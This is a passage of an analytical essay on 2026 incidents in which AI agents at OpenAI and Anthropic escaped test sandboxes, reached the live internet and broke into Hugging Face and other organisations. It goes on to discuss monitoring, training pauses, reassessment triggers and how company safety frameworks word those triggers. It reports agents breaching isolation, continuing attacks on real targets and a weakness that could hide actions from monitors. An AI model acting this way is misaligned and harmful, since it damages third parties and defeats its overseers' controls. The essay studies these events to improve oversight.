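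The server's login was another weakness. OpenAI had given many agents the same login, and in May they used it to write messages without exploiting a flaw. A login that could only read packages would have blocked that route, though not necessarily the later ones.

*OpenAI offers straight-laced postmortem*, a post on LessWrong, criticises staff who saw early signs but did not halt the work or tell their superiors. OpenAI now says it should have responded earlier to some of those signs. They were probably harder to interpret at the time, because models often cheat on tests in harmless ways, and staff would get little done if they stopped every such run. But unauthorized internet access from a supposedly isolated environment is a much clearer reason to stop than cheating in general.

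OpenAI was already using software to check models' written reasoning during many training runs, but it didn't apply these monitors to the evaluations in the incident. It later replayed the recorded activity through its newer monitoring system. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This is good evidence that monitoring would have helped, but the test was easier than a real one because OpenAI knew what had happened when it improved the system.

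OpenAI asked the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research to examine the agents' behaviour. A commenter on their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, objects that it wasn't independent because OpenAI could redact it and could refuse the organisations access in future. The objection suggests that an outside review and an internal one may leave out the same things, and would then provide less assurance than two independent checks. It doesn't show that any of the report's findings are wrong.

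### Anthropic's three breaches

OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on July 21. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its own records for similar cases. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations in six of the 141,006 evaluation runs reviewed. Four of those six runs affected the same organisation.

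Anthropic had mistakenly told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. Irregular, an outside company that provided the test environments, had left the connection open because of a misunderstanding with Anthropic, and neither company knew. The models used this connection and, unlike OpenAI's agents, did not need unknown software flaws to get out.

The earliest of these incidents dated from April and went unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic found signs of internet access on July 23, the first day it looked, and stopped all its cyber evaluations. It identified all three incidents the next day and notified Irregular and the organisations on July 27. It had reached two of the three organisations by July 30, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

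The evidence was in Anthropic's records, but a small routine sample would probably have missed it. Someone who read 1,000 of the 141,006 runs at random would have had only about a 4% chance of seeing any of the six. Testing the connection before the evaluations started would have taken much less effort and been more likely to find the fault. Anthropic says that careful checks of every route to the internet, live monitoring and a more thorough review of the records would have helped.

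The three models responded differently to signs that a target was real. Opus 4.7 continued its attack, Mythos 5 considered the possibility but dismissed it, and an internal research model, the newest of the three, eventually stopped. This may reflect progress in training, but Anthropic acknowledges that the situations differed and aren't a controlled comparison. A security reviewer shouldn't rely on a model to notice that its sandbox is open.

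Two disclosures in nine days don't establish an industry pattern, as the law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautions in *What Anthropic's July 30 evaluation review adds for organizations deploying AI agents*, and they shouldn't be used to estimate a general rate. But at both companies, as in AISI's tests with the internet on, staff had relaxed safeguards for testing and so depended more on the test environment. Both companies also assumed that this environment was more isolated than it was.

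### OpenAI's pauses in August and September

Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused research-cluster work in which frontier models could run code or use tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then decided workload by workload what could resume. OpenAI treated the research model behind most of the attack more strictly, stopping all training and use of it by July 25 and restricting access to its weights.

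The possibility that Astra would be rated "Critical" became a second reason for caution on August 7. Astra hadn't taken part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet its stricter security requirements.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on August 18, 2026, describes the wider response. OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold. For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, it now required monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations that used tools. For Astra, it extended this to any use with tools, and applied its strictest security requirements to all Astra and other cyber-related work. Many workloads stayed paused until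 staff had moved them to the new environments.

The new rules also limit how long staff can debate an alert. If the monitors find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under this rule, an alert like the one on June 27 would probably have stopped the evaluation if the monitors had classed it as serious enough.

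OpenAI estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the model activity being monitored. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) overstates this as a fifth of a computing cluster. If the monitored activity uses 100 units, the monitors use about 20 more, which is a sixth of the combined total. The estimate doesn't cover work that isn't monitored. Monitoring still uses a lot of computing power, and OpenAI says the amount varies considerably between workloads.

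It is hard to say which event caused the August pause. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes the pause as the first time OpenAI had paused any AI development over safety. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", although the incident had made them more urgent. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) notes that in February Anthropic had loosened its own commitment to pause.

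OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28, after putting the new requirements in place, but kept some smaller experiments on hold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports a test based on the July incident, in which models faced ExploitGym's hardest tasks and had a chance to attack the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to attack them in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. This supports the claim that Astra was better behaved in that situation, but the test didn't cover the isolation of the training environment, which failed again three weeks later.

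On September 20, a research model in training used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI's monitors flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. In July, the agents had been back on the internet for 11 days before the alert that led to their discovery. The isolation failed both times, but the monitoring worked in September because it didn't depend on the isolation.

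OpenAI paused training of its most capable models for 11 days. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents attack its own research environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that the agents used previously unknown software flaws and configuration mistakes to escape sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed these problems and resumed training on October 1. It said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, but routes that are harder to exploit may remain.

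OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on October 23, describes the new arrangement as an "offline world". Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* explains that agents practise on stored copies of web pages. OpenAI will keep frontier training offline until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but hasn't said what improvements would be enough. Reviewers will have to decide this later, possibly when researchers are already asking for internet access.

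In a pilot review, METR and Redwood Research had meanwhile found several other weaknesses, including one that could have let agents keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI told the two organisations that it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but neither had verified this. OpenAI's improvement between July and September came largely from monitoring, so if agents could evade the monitors, a failure of isolation might again go unnoticed for days.

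In November, OpenAI added a formal safety review step. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says a model must pass one review before it moves from research to internal deployment, and another before external deployment. At each stage, OpenAI assesses whether the combined protections are sufficient for what the model can do and what it has access to. This would help with planned moves between stages. The failures in July and September happened within the research stage, so they show that checks are also needed when a setting changes but no move is planned.

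### Evidence on shorter reviews

A company can keep every step of a review and still weaken it by allowing less time. In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that some people testing OpenAI's models had days for work that had taken months with GPT-4. Johannes Heidecke, who then led OpenAI's work on preparing for severe risks, replied that automation had helped the company strike "a good balance", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*.

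Both could be right. In an hour, a program can run the same thousand questions that once took a team several weeks, and do it just as well, but it can't replace a tester who spends those weeks trying odd ideas and following up strange results. To find out what a shorter review misses, OpenAI could have separate teams give the same model a short and a long review, then publish what only the long one found. If those findings were minor across several models, that would be good evidence for the shorter review.

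Software development provides some evidence about what happens when reviewers have more to review. He and colleagues (July 2026) studied 802 developers, who submitted pull requests (proposed changes to shared code) at 2.09 times their baseline rate. The share that reviewers merged into the code stayed flat, as did the share later reverted.

These flat rates are evidence against the most obvious concern, that reviewers with twice as many changes to review would approve much more broken code. If they had, colleagues would probably have noticed many of the failures and undone the changes. The rates also suggest that the extra changes weren't conspicuously worse than the earlier ones.

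But if the failure rate stays flat while the volume of changes more than doubles, the number of failures more than doubles too. If 2% of 1,000 changes need reverting, that is 20 changes. At 2.09 times the volume, it is about 42. Each one takes someone's time and may do harm before it is undone.

The revert rate also counts only faults that someone noticed and fixed by reverting the change. A change that breaks a web page might be reverted within an hour, but one that connects a sandbox to the internet may cause no trouble for months, as in Anthropic's case, and would count as a success during that time. If hurried reviewers miss more faults of this second kind, the revert rate may not change. It also doesn't distinguish a harmless mistake from one that exposes a model's weights.

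The flat merge rate is similarly ambiguous. Reviewers may have kept up their standards by working longer or using better tools. Or they may have spent half as long on each change and approved the usual share. Planting faults or having a specialist re-examine a random sample of approved changes could show which happened.

### The case for faster review

Slow review can make a system less safe. If a researcher has to wait six weeks for access, she may borrow a colleague's login, and the company then loses the record of who did what. Delay also holds up useful work, including safety research. When OpenAI moved its paused workloads to more secure environments, it put safety and alignment work first, which suggests that some of that work had been paused.

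Reviewers waste their limited time if they spend it equally on every request. Suppose a team has 200 hours for 100 requests, or two hours each, and 80 of them are routine, such as renewing a tester's read-only login. If automated checks reduce the routine reviews to 15 minutes each, the team spends 20 hours on them and has nine hours for each of the 20 requests that could do serious harm. Someone may classify a request as routine when it isn't, so the company should occasionally give a few routine requests the full review.

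Machines do some checks faster and better than people. A program can test every sandbox for an outside connection whenever the sandbox starts, which no person would do by hand. OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. This would make review much faster, but models with similar training may overlook the same faults, as in the earlier example of a shared blind spot. People and tools from outside the company would then be more useful as an additional check, even if they found fewer faults.

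Speed is also most useful for stopping a run. A false alarm that stops an evaluation for an afternoon does little harm compared with a real breach, so it makes sense to let one responder stop a run within minutes. Restarting it should take longer and involve a second person, as OpenAI's quick restart in July showed.

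## What a reassessment trigger is

A reassessment trigger is a particular event or measurement that requires an organisation to re-examine an earlier decision, such as the decision to allow a run. Stopping a run within minutes deals with the immediate danger, but someone still has to decide whether the judgement that allowed it was sound. A decision can also need re-examining when nothing has gone wrong. AISI, for example, was slow to reconsider its decision to give test agents internet access.

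### The parts of a trigger

A complete trigger has five parts:

1. a signal that someone measures
2. a level of that signal that counts
3. a person responsible for the review
4. a deadline
5. a rule for what happens to access until the review ends

Suppose the company behind Larch lets 500 vetted chemists use it without the filter. Its trigger might read: "If the weekly count of unfiltered accounts exceeds 600, the head of safety completes a new risk assessment within 15 working days, and nobody gets a new unfiltered account until it is finished." Anyone who can see the account count and the date of the assessment can check whether the company followed this rule.

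"We will review the assessment as appropriate," by contrast, has no signal, level, deadline or rule about access, and it doesn't specify who in the company is responsible. The number of accounts could grow to 5,000 without the company breaking its promise, as long as nobody found a review appropriate. "We will reassess if capabilities increase significantly" is a little better because it includes a signal. "We will reassess every six months" has a signal and a level, but if the review is three months late, no particular person is responsible and the model stays available.

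A trigger based on a measurement works only if someone takes the measurement. METR publishes a widely used measure of how long a task a model can complete, but warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it may skip some releases entirely. In mid-2026 it listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models without a figure. A trigger that relied on METR's figure for one of these models would not have fired, however capable the model was. The review deadline must also allow enough time for the evaluation. METR needs at least one to two weeks for an evaluation, so a review that depends on one can't finish in three days.

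The rule about access affects how people treat the other four parts. If access continues unchanged, a product team loses nothing when the review takes a long time. Staff may hesitate to report the signal if doing so stops access completely. Freezing access at its current level is often a reasonable compromise, because existing users can keep working and the company still has a reason to finish the review. A freeze isn't enough if the signal is ongoing misuse.

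### Thresholds, alerts and scheduled reviews

A reassessment trigger is a condition that commits a developer to review its assessment of a model, though the review may conclude that nothing needs to change. It differs from a capability threshold, which commits the developer to stronger safeguards once a model crosses it. Both can use the same measurement. For instance, a company might reopen its assessment when a model scores 40% on a hacking test and require stronger safeguards at 60%.

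An alert warns that something may be wrong now. Staff can deal with it without reopening the decision to allow the activity, as OpenAI's on-call staff did on June 27, when they advised that the ExploitGym run didn't need to stop. A reassessment trigger could also have required the sandbox's approval to be reconsidered after any unauthorised internet access.

A scheduled review happens on a set date, whatever else has changed. It is a reassessment trigger if it reopens the risk decision. A quarterly check for stale accounts is a useful access review, but it doesn't reopen that decision.

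### Kinds of trigger

Most triggers belong to one of seven kinds. Clear cases are easy to agree on, so borderline cases are a better test of how well a company has written its triggers.

| Kind | Clear case | Borderline case |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Six months have passed since the last full assessment | The date arrives two weeks after a review that covered only the filter |
| Training compute or capability | The company trains a new Larch with four times the computing power | A cheap round of extra training raises Larch's chemistry score from 61% to 64% |
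| Number or kind of users | The company opens the unfiltered version to the public | A large firm buys an approved laboratory and wants accounts for its own chemists |
| Affordances | Larch gets internet access | Larch gets access to an internal server that can reach the internet |
| Changed safeguards | The company removes the filter for some users | A new filter blocks far fewer harmless requests but misses slightly more harmful ones |
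| Incidents | A user gets usable instructions for a weapon | The filter stops an attempt that came closer to success than any before |
| Outside changes | Someone publishes a prompting method that doubles similar models' scores on hacking tasks | A rival claims that its new open-weight model matches Larch, but no outsider has tested it |

OpenAI's agents reached the internet through a server that would look like a minor addition on a request form. A trigger for affordances should therefore cover what a model can reach indirectly.

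Training compute is an attractive signal because the company knows it before training ends and can measure it fairly precisely. But models can also improve without more of it. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, report that the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, rose from about 10% to about 25% during 2025. They say that this and similar gains came largely without larger training runs, so a trigger based on compute alone could have missed them.

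The last kind can justify either looser or tighter restrictions. If a rival released an equally capable open-weight model, the company might be justified in loosening its restrictions on Larch, but a new prompting method could make Larch more dangerous even if the company changed nothing.

### Risk indicators and control indicators

An assessment can go out of date because a model has become more dangerous or because its protections have become weaker. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, SaferAI, 2025) proposes measuring the two separately. A key risk indicator is a measurable stand-in for the risk, such as a model's score on a set of hacking tasks. A key control indicator measures how well the protections work, using a stand-in such as the monthly number of API exchanges in which users get past the safeguards.

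Campos and colleagues pair the indicators in an if-then rule. In their fictional example, if a model scores 60% on Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, the company must meet level 3 on RAND's security scale. The aim is to keep the yearly risk of economic damage on the order of $500 million below 1%. Once a company sets any two of the tolerated risk, the level of ability and the level of protection, the third is determined.

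This pairing shows why a trigger based on ability alone isn't enough. If the model's score rises from 55% to 65%, the company needs better security. If the score stays at 60% but an audit finds that security has slipped to level 2, the company also needs better security, even though the model hasn't changed. Campos and colleagues would also track signals outside the company, such as growing criminal use of language models or changes in the tools people combine with them. They acknowledge that it is still hard to link a test score to a risk numerically. The 1% in their example illustrates the form of such a rule, but nobody has measured it.

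### How much can change between reviews

A fixed interval is simple to write and check, but the right length depends on how fast things change. METR's 50% time horizon gives some idea of how fast AI capabilities are changing. METR estimates how long skilled people take to do each task in a set, mostly in software, and fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from the human time. The horizon is the human time at which the predicted chance is 50%. The horizon measures task difficulty and doesn't show how long a model can work unattended.

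*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR (2026) used a larger set of tasks and estimated a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a round figure of four months.

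If a measure doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*) in *t* months. With a seven-month doubling time, it grows by a factor of 2^(6/7), or about 1.8, in six months.

| Doubling time | Growth over six months | Longest interval that keeps growth to 1.5 times |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.8 times | 4.1 months |
| 4 months | 2.8 times | 2.3 months |
| 89 days | 4.1 times | 52 days |

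A company that chose a six-month interval because it expected growth of 1.8 times could therefore face more than twice that growth if the fastest estimate is right. Bengio and colleagues had a similar problem with their annual report on AI safety and began publishing updates between editions.

But these rates compare the best models at successive dates, and the horizon of an unchanged copy of Larch doesn't double. The rates matter when an approval covers "our latest model", when a company replaces a model without changing its name, or when an assessment depends on what rivals offer. For an unchanged model, reassessing at a fixed interval mainly limits how long better prompts, new tools and new kinds of misuse can go unexamined, and METR's rates don't measure how quickly those develop.

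### Growth in time horizon is not growth in risk

The time horizon has also become hard to measure. When METR changed its set of tasks in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, even though the two estimates covered mostly the same models. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more and used estimates for the rest. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

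METR's update of November 20 added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America reports continued exponential gains on some capabilities but weaker results on tasks that required judgement. In one such task, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful.

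Even a perfectly measured time horizon would be a poor measure of risk, because equal multiples aren't equal steps in difficulty. Using data from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

METR's tasks are also tidier than most real work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that a program must be able to score every task, which excludes work that needs judgement, and that no task involves other agents. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the benchmark with data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google, and finds that models succeed 80% of the time on real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after his own adjustments, and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's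 measure were 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. Part of this gap probably arises because METR times newcomers, and an expert who knows a project can work up to ten times faster. Even a tenfold difference would leave a factor of three or four.

Naam's objection is a strong argument against using the horizon to predict what models can do in a company, but it is less reassuring about misuse, because an attacker may be able to try a task many times and needs only one success. In both cases, harm depends on things the horizon doesn't measure. A rise from two hours to eight may add nothing to the risk if the attacker still lacks a laboratory, while a much smaller rise may add a lot if it lets a model complete the one step it used to fail. A jump in the horizon is a good reason to reopen an assessment, but the assessors still have to find out what the model can now do that affects the risk.

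### Missed changes, false alarms and safety margins

Lowering a trigger's threshold catches more of the changes that matter but also produces more false alarms. Suppose the company makes 200 changes a year to Larch and its users, and four of them make the old assessment wrong. A sensitive trigger might catch all four but also reopen the assessment for 60 harmless changes. A less sensitive one might catch two and reopen it for five harmless changes. The company must decide whether catching two more important changes is worth 55 more false alarms.

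How low to set the trigger level depends on the possible harm and on how much work each alarm causes. If a half-day check is enough to dismiss a false alarm, 55 false alarms take about 28 working days. If each requires a two-week assessment, they take 110 weeks, and staff will probably start looking for reasons to ignore alarms. A short first check therefore makes a lower level practical.

The level should also be lower than the one at which the company thinks its safeguards would fail. Suppose they would fail at a true time horizon of eight hours, and the company often replaces Larch with a better version. A trigger set at eight hours would come too late if the measurement was too low, or if new versions improved during measurement and review. For Claude Opus 4.5, the top of METR's confidence interval was 2.3 times the estimate. If measurement and review take two months and the horizon doubles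 every four months, it grows by a factor of 1.4 in that time. To allow for both, the company would need to divide eight hours by about 2.3 × 1.4 = 3.2, which puts the trigger at 2.5 hours.

With an interval as wide as the one for Opus 4.6, whose upper bound was 5.5 times the estimate, the same calculation puts the trigger at about one hour. The best models passed that level in 2025, so nearly every new top model would set it off. The company would then need a better measurement, since lowering the trigger would only set it off more often.

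### Small changes that add up

Small changes can add up to a large one without any of them setting off a trigger. Suppose a trigger reopens Larch's approval if the number of unfiltered accounts grows by more than 20% in a month. If the number grows by 10% every month, 500 accounts become about 1,570 in a year without a review.

Different kinds of change can combine in the same way. Suppose the trigger is a 20% rise in expected harmful uses. The company adds accounts, loosens a filter, raises the query limit and connects a new tool, and each change raises the expected number by 15%. No single change reaches the trigger, but if their effects multiply, the four together raise the expected number by about 75% (1.15⁴ ≈ 1.75). A different team might make each change and keep an accurate record of it.

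The remedy is to compare current conditions with those in the last full assessment instead of those before the latest change. The account trigger would then go off in the second month, when the number of accounts is 21% above its starting point, and the other trigger would go off at the second change. Someone has to keep a single list of every change since that assessment. A quick check of one change shouldn't reset the comparison, or the company could start again from zero every month. Full assessments can also drift, like a moving baseline for marginal risk, so reviewers should compare conditions with the first one too.

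### Fixed levels or discretion

Critics can fairly call any fixed level arbitrary, because nobody can show that 600 accounts are safe and 601 are dangerous. People can also game a fixed level. A team that wants to avoid a review might stop at 600 accounts, test a model with weak prompts or choose the benchmark on which the model does worst. A fixed level can also become useless when the measure behind it stops working, as METR's measure did above 16 hours.

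A dispute about Anthropic shows both the weaknesses and the value of a fixed level. According to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors), the company set a threshold at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one year. By then, Anthropic plans to have better protection against theft and to monitor all its internal AI development. This makes it a capability threshold rather than a reassessment trigger, but a trigger would have the same problems. In August 2026, Anthropic said it didn't believe its models had reached the threshold.

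METR then spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data and estimated that by October the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, though the true figure could be between 1.3 and 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's own index of test results gave 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR's Ajeya Cotra, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thought Anthropic seemed to have passed its threshold already.

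A threshold of 2 doesn't settle whether reassessment is due when the estimate is 1.9 and its range extends to both sides of 2, unless the rule also says whether the central estimate or one end of the range counts. The result also depends on the data used. An earlier Anthropic document gave a speed-up of 1.7 times, and METR explained that its own figure was higher because it included models the company hadn't released. Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers. Still, the numerical threshold gave Cotra something definite to dispute. She couldn't have compared METR's result with a promise to act on "significant" acceleration.

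Discretion allows an expert to notice a danger nobody listed and ignore a number that is no longer meaningful. But the people who exercise it often have a launch date to meet. Campos and colleagues warn that deadlines and performance targets can lead senior managers to compromise safety, and that bad news may not reach them because each layer of management prefers to report good news. They recommend appointing a senior risk officer who challenges these decisions without making them, and doing most of the risk work before the final training run, when there is less commercial pressure.

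The objection that levels are arbitrary is much weaker against triggers than against final decisions. A badly chosen trigger causes an unnecessary or late review, whereas a badly chosen release limit could block a useful product or allow a dangerous one. Companies can also choose levels more carefully. Campos and colleagues suggest asking a panel of experts which hacking task a model would have to complete to raise a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large company by 10 percentage points. The answer would still be a judgement, but the experts would make it before anyone knew which product it might delay.

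It seems better to use fixed levels to decide when a review must start and to leave its conclusion to the reviewers' discretion. Staff should be free to start a review below the level if something worries them, but nobody who wants the launch should be able to waive a review above it. A team can still game the trigger by influencing the measurement, though using several signals and having someone outside the team run the tests both make this harder.

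## Triggers in AI companies' safety frameworks

AI companies' safety frameworks usually describe the kinds of change that call for a new assessment and let the company decide whether a particular change is large enough. Several companies used to give numbers, such as a fourfold increase in a measure of training or a sixfold rise in performance, but have since dropped them. Outsiders can often tell which kinds of change a company should consider, but not whether a particular change requires a new assessment.

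### The current texts

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) collects the frameworks that twelve companies had published by September 2026 and traces how seven of them changed. The table gives one important rule for each of eight companies.

| Company and latest version | Signal | Level or deadline | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Time since the last Risk Report | Three to six months | A new report on its models' risks |
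| OpenAI, April 2025 | A new model, or new conditions for an old one | Existing reports no longer reasonably apply; before deployment | Dangerous models wait until safeguards are sufficient |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Anything that weakens the case for an earlier decision | The justification is materially undermined | Another look at the decision |
| Meta, April 2026 | Tests of a model without its protections | High risk threshold; before external release | No release without strong evidence that the protections withstand attack |
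| Microsoft, February 2026 | Time since the last discussion of the framework | Twelve months at most | A discussion of how to improve the framework |
| Amazon, February 2025 | A major update to a deployed model | Could meaningfully increase its abilities; before the update | New tests |
| xAI, June 2026 | Assessment of each risk it has identified | Acceptable, with a margin of security | A judgement on whether the overall risk is acceptable |
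| Naver, July 2026 | Launch of an AI system | Separate criteria for context, use and impact | An assessment before launch and evaluations afterwards |

OpenAI's and Meta's rules keep a model from its users until the company has finished assessing it, so they don't need a separate deadline. A deadline matters more when people are already using the model. OpenAI promises to review its safeguards if it finds "reasonable evidence" that they aren't working as expected. This incident-based trigger sets no deadline for the review and doesn't limit access in the meantime.

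OpenAI's text is older than all the others except Amazon's. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI announced a rewrite on August 18 because the document, most of which dates from December 2023, no longer fitted the systems the company was building. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published the new version by the end of November.

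The delay matters because version 2 did not specify safeguards for models at the "Critical" level. It requires OpenAI to halt further development of such a model until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level, but when it rated Astra as Critical on September 1, its announcement still linked to the April 2025 framework. The announcement also has a section on the safeguards that critical capabilities require, which OpenAI may regard as the missing specification. If so, OpenAI set the standard at the same time as it made the decision the standard governs, which is weaker evidence of restraint than setting it earlier would have been.

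### What the wording decides

OpenAI's framework applies to an existing model after a "significant change in the deployment conditions", for example when OpenAI enables fine-tuning, releases the weights or adds significant new features. The rule covers wider access to an unchanged model, which a trigger based on training compute would miss.

The second condition is that the change must make the existing report on the model's capabilities or safeguards "no longer reasonably applicable". Somebody has to compare the new conditions with the old report to find out whether the rule applies, which is itself a small review. Because the old report is the baseline, small changes can add up until the rule applies.

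Google DeepMind's rule calls for reassessment when something has materially undermined the justification for an earlier decision. Such a rule can cover incidents, new users and outside discoveries without listing them. But it depends on a detailed record of the justification, and people can disagree about which failures count as "materially" undermining it. DeepMind has given itself more discretion in a related rule. According to Zhu, version 2.0 of its framework committed the company to updating safety cases through red-teaming, in which testers attack the system. Version 3.0 allowed updates "if deemed necessary".

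Microsoft's rule is the easiest to check because it depends only on the date. Until February 2026, the company promised an explicit discussion every six months of how its framework might need to improve. It now promises one at least every twelve months. Both versions concern the framework, not any particular model. If Microsoft gave a model internet access between discussions, this rule wouldn't require anyone to reconsider that model's risk, even at the next discussion.

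Naver, a South Korean technology company, used to combine a scheduled trigger with a performance trigger. Its 2024 framework set a goal of evaluating AI systems every quarter, or sooner if their performance had increased sixfold. The schedule was meant to catch slow changes, and the performance trigger was meant to catch sudden ones. How much the performance trigger added depends on what Naver meant by performance. If performance grew like METR's time horizon, doubling every four months, a sixfold increase would take more than ten months, so the quarterly evaluation would always come first. Performance would have to double about every five weeks to increase sixfold within a quarter.

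In July 2026, Naver replaced this rule with separate criteria for context, use case and impact. These criteria probably fit risk better, because the same model can be harmless in a shopping assistant and dangerous in a control room. But Naver could have kept the quarterly date as well, since without it outsiders have no simple way to tell that an evaluation is late.

### Anthropic from version 2.2 to version 3.4

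Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) contained one of the most definite triggers that any company has published. A model needed a comprehensive assessment in either of two cases:

- its "effective compute" had grown at least fourfold
- six months' worth of fine-tuning and other improvements in elicitation had accumulated

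Effective compute combines the computing power used in training with gains in the efficiency of the training methods. Anthropic measured the second condition in calendar time because it had no more precise way to estimate the effect of these improvements. Its Responsible Scaling Officer could also call for an assessment earlier. A new group of users or a new tool would not have met either numerical condition, so even this trigger covered only some of the ways an assessment can go out of date.

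In October 2024, Anthropic doubled the interval from three months to six to avoid rushed elicitation. Anthropic (2026) explains in the policy's version history that it had completed one round of evaluations three days late, and that the extra days had improved the results. Avoiding rushed elicitation is sensible, since a poor test can miss a dangerous ability. However, a short grace period would have dealt with a three-day delay without allowing another three months between assessments.

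Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, replaced the trigger with Risk Reports every three to six months. In these reports, Anthropic describes its models' abilities, how they might cause harm and the protections in place, then says whether it thinks the benefits justify the risks. Version 3.3 revised the approach to "off-cycle" updates, which cover the risks of individual models between regular reports.

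The new rule is stronger than the old one in some ways and weaker in others, although Zhu classifies it as weaker. It requires a report every three to six months, which is at least as frequent as the old six-month assessment, and the report covers safeguards as well as abilities. However, the new rule has no automatic response to rapid progress. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives an example in which effective compute grows 9 times a year at the normal pace and 81 times at double the pace. At the normal pace, a fourfold increase takes about 7.6 months, so the old rule's six-month condition would have applied before its fourfold condition. At double the pace, a fourfold increase takes 3.8 months, so the fourfold condition would have applied first. A company that waited six months for its next report would have models with nine times the effective compute.

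Anthropic still uses numbers elsewhere in the policy, including in the threshold for AI research that METR's Ajeya Cotra thought it had passed. Anthropic crosses that threshold if AI progress doubles, or if a model could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The doubling is relative to both the expected rate and the fastest rate Anthropic has seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI, and automation must plausibly have caused much of the increase. Version 3.1 clarified that the policy means double the progress, not double the productivity of researchers, but two of the comparisons still require judgement.

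Since version 3.2 of Anthropic's framework, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, has been able to request an external review of a Risk Report. The Trust must also approve the reviewers.

An earlier change, made in a footnote in version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, narrowed the ASL-3 Security Standard, a set of protections that Anthropic requires for more dangerous models. The threats covered by the standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning employees or others with inside access who work for a government. From May 14, 2025, they excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Anthropic called this a minor revision and published a redline, a copy with every change marked.

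Anthropic put the ASL-3 protections into effect later that month. The narrower wording allowed Anthropic to meet its standard without being able to stop a skilled employee with access to the weights, one of the main threats that an access review exists to catch. It may also have been a more honest description of what the company's controls could do.

### Five changes under three frameworks

Suppose the company behind Larch adopts the current framework of OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta. Larch can give people with basic scientific training significant help in making a known chemical weapon. That puts it above OpenAI's "High" threshold and Anthropic's lowest threshold for chemical and biological weapons. Assume it also crosses Meta's high risk threshold. The company then considers five changes.

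| Change | OpenAI | Anthropic | Meta's rule for high-risk models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers can fine-tune Larch | Named as an example; reassess if the old reports no longer fit | Protections must stay at least as robust | Protections must still withstand attack |
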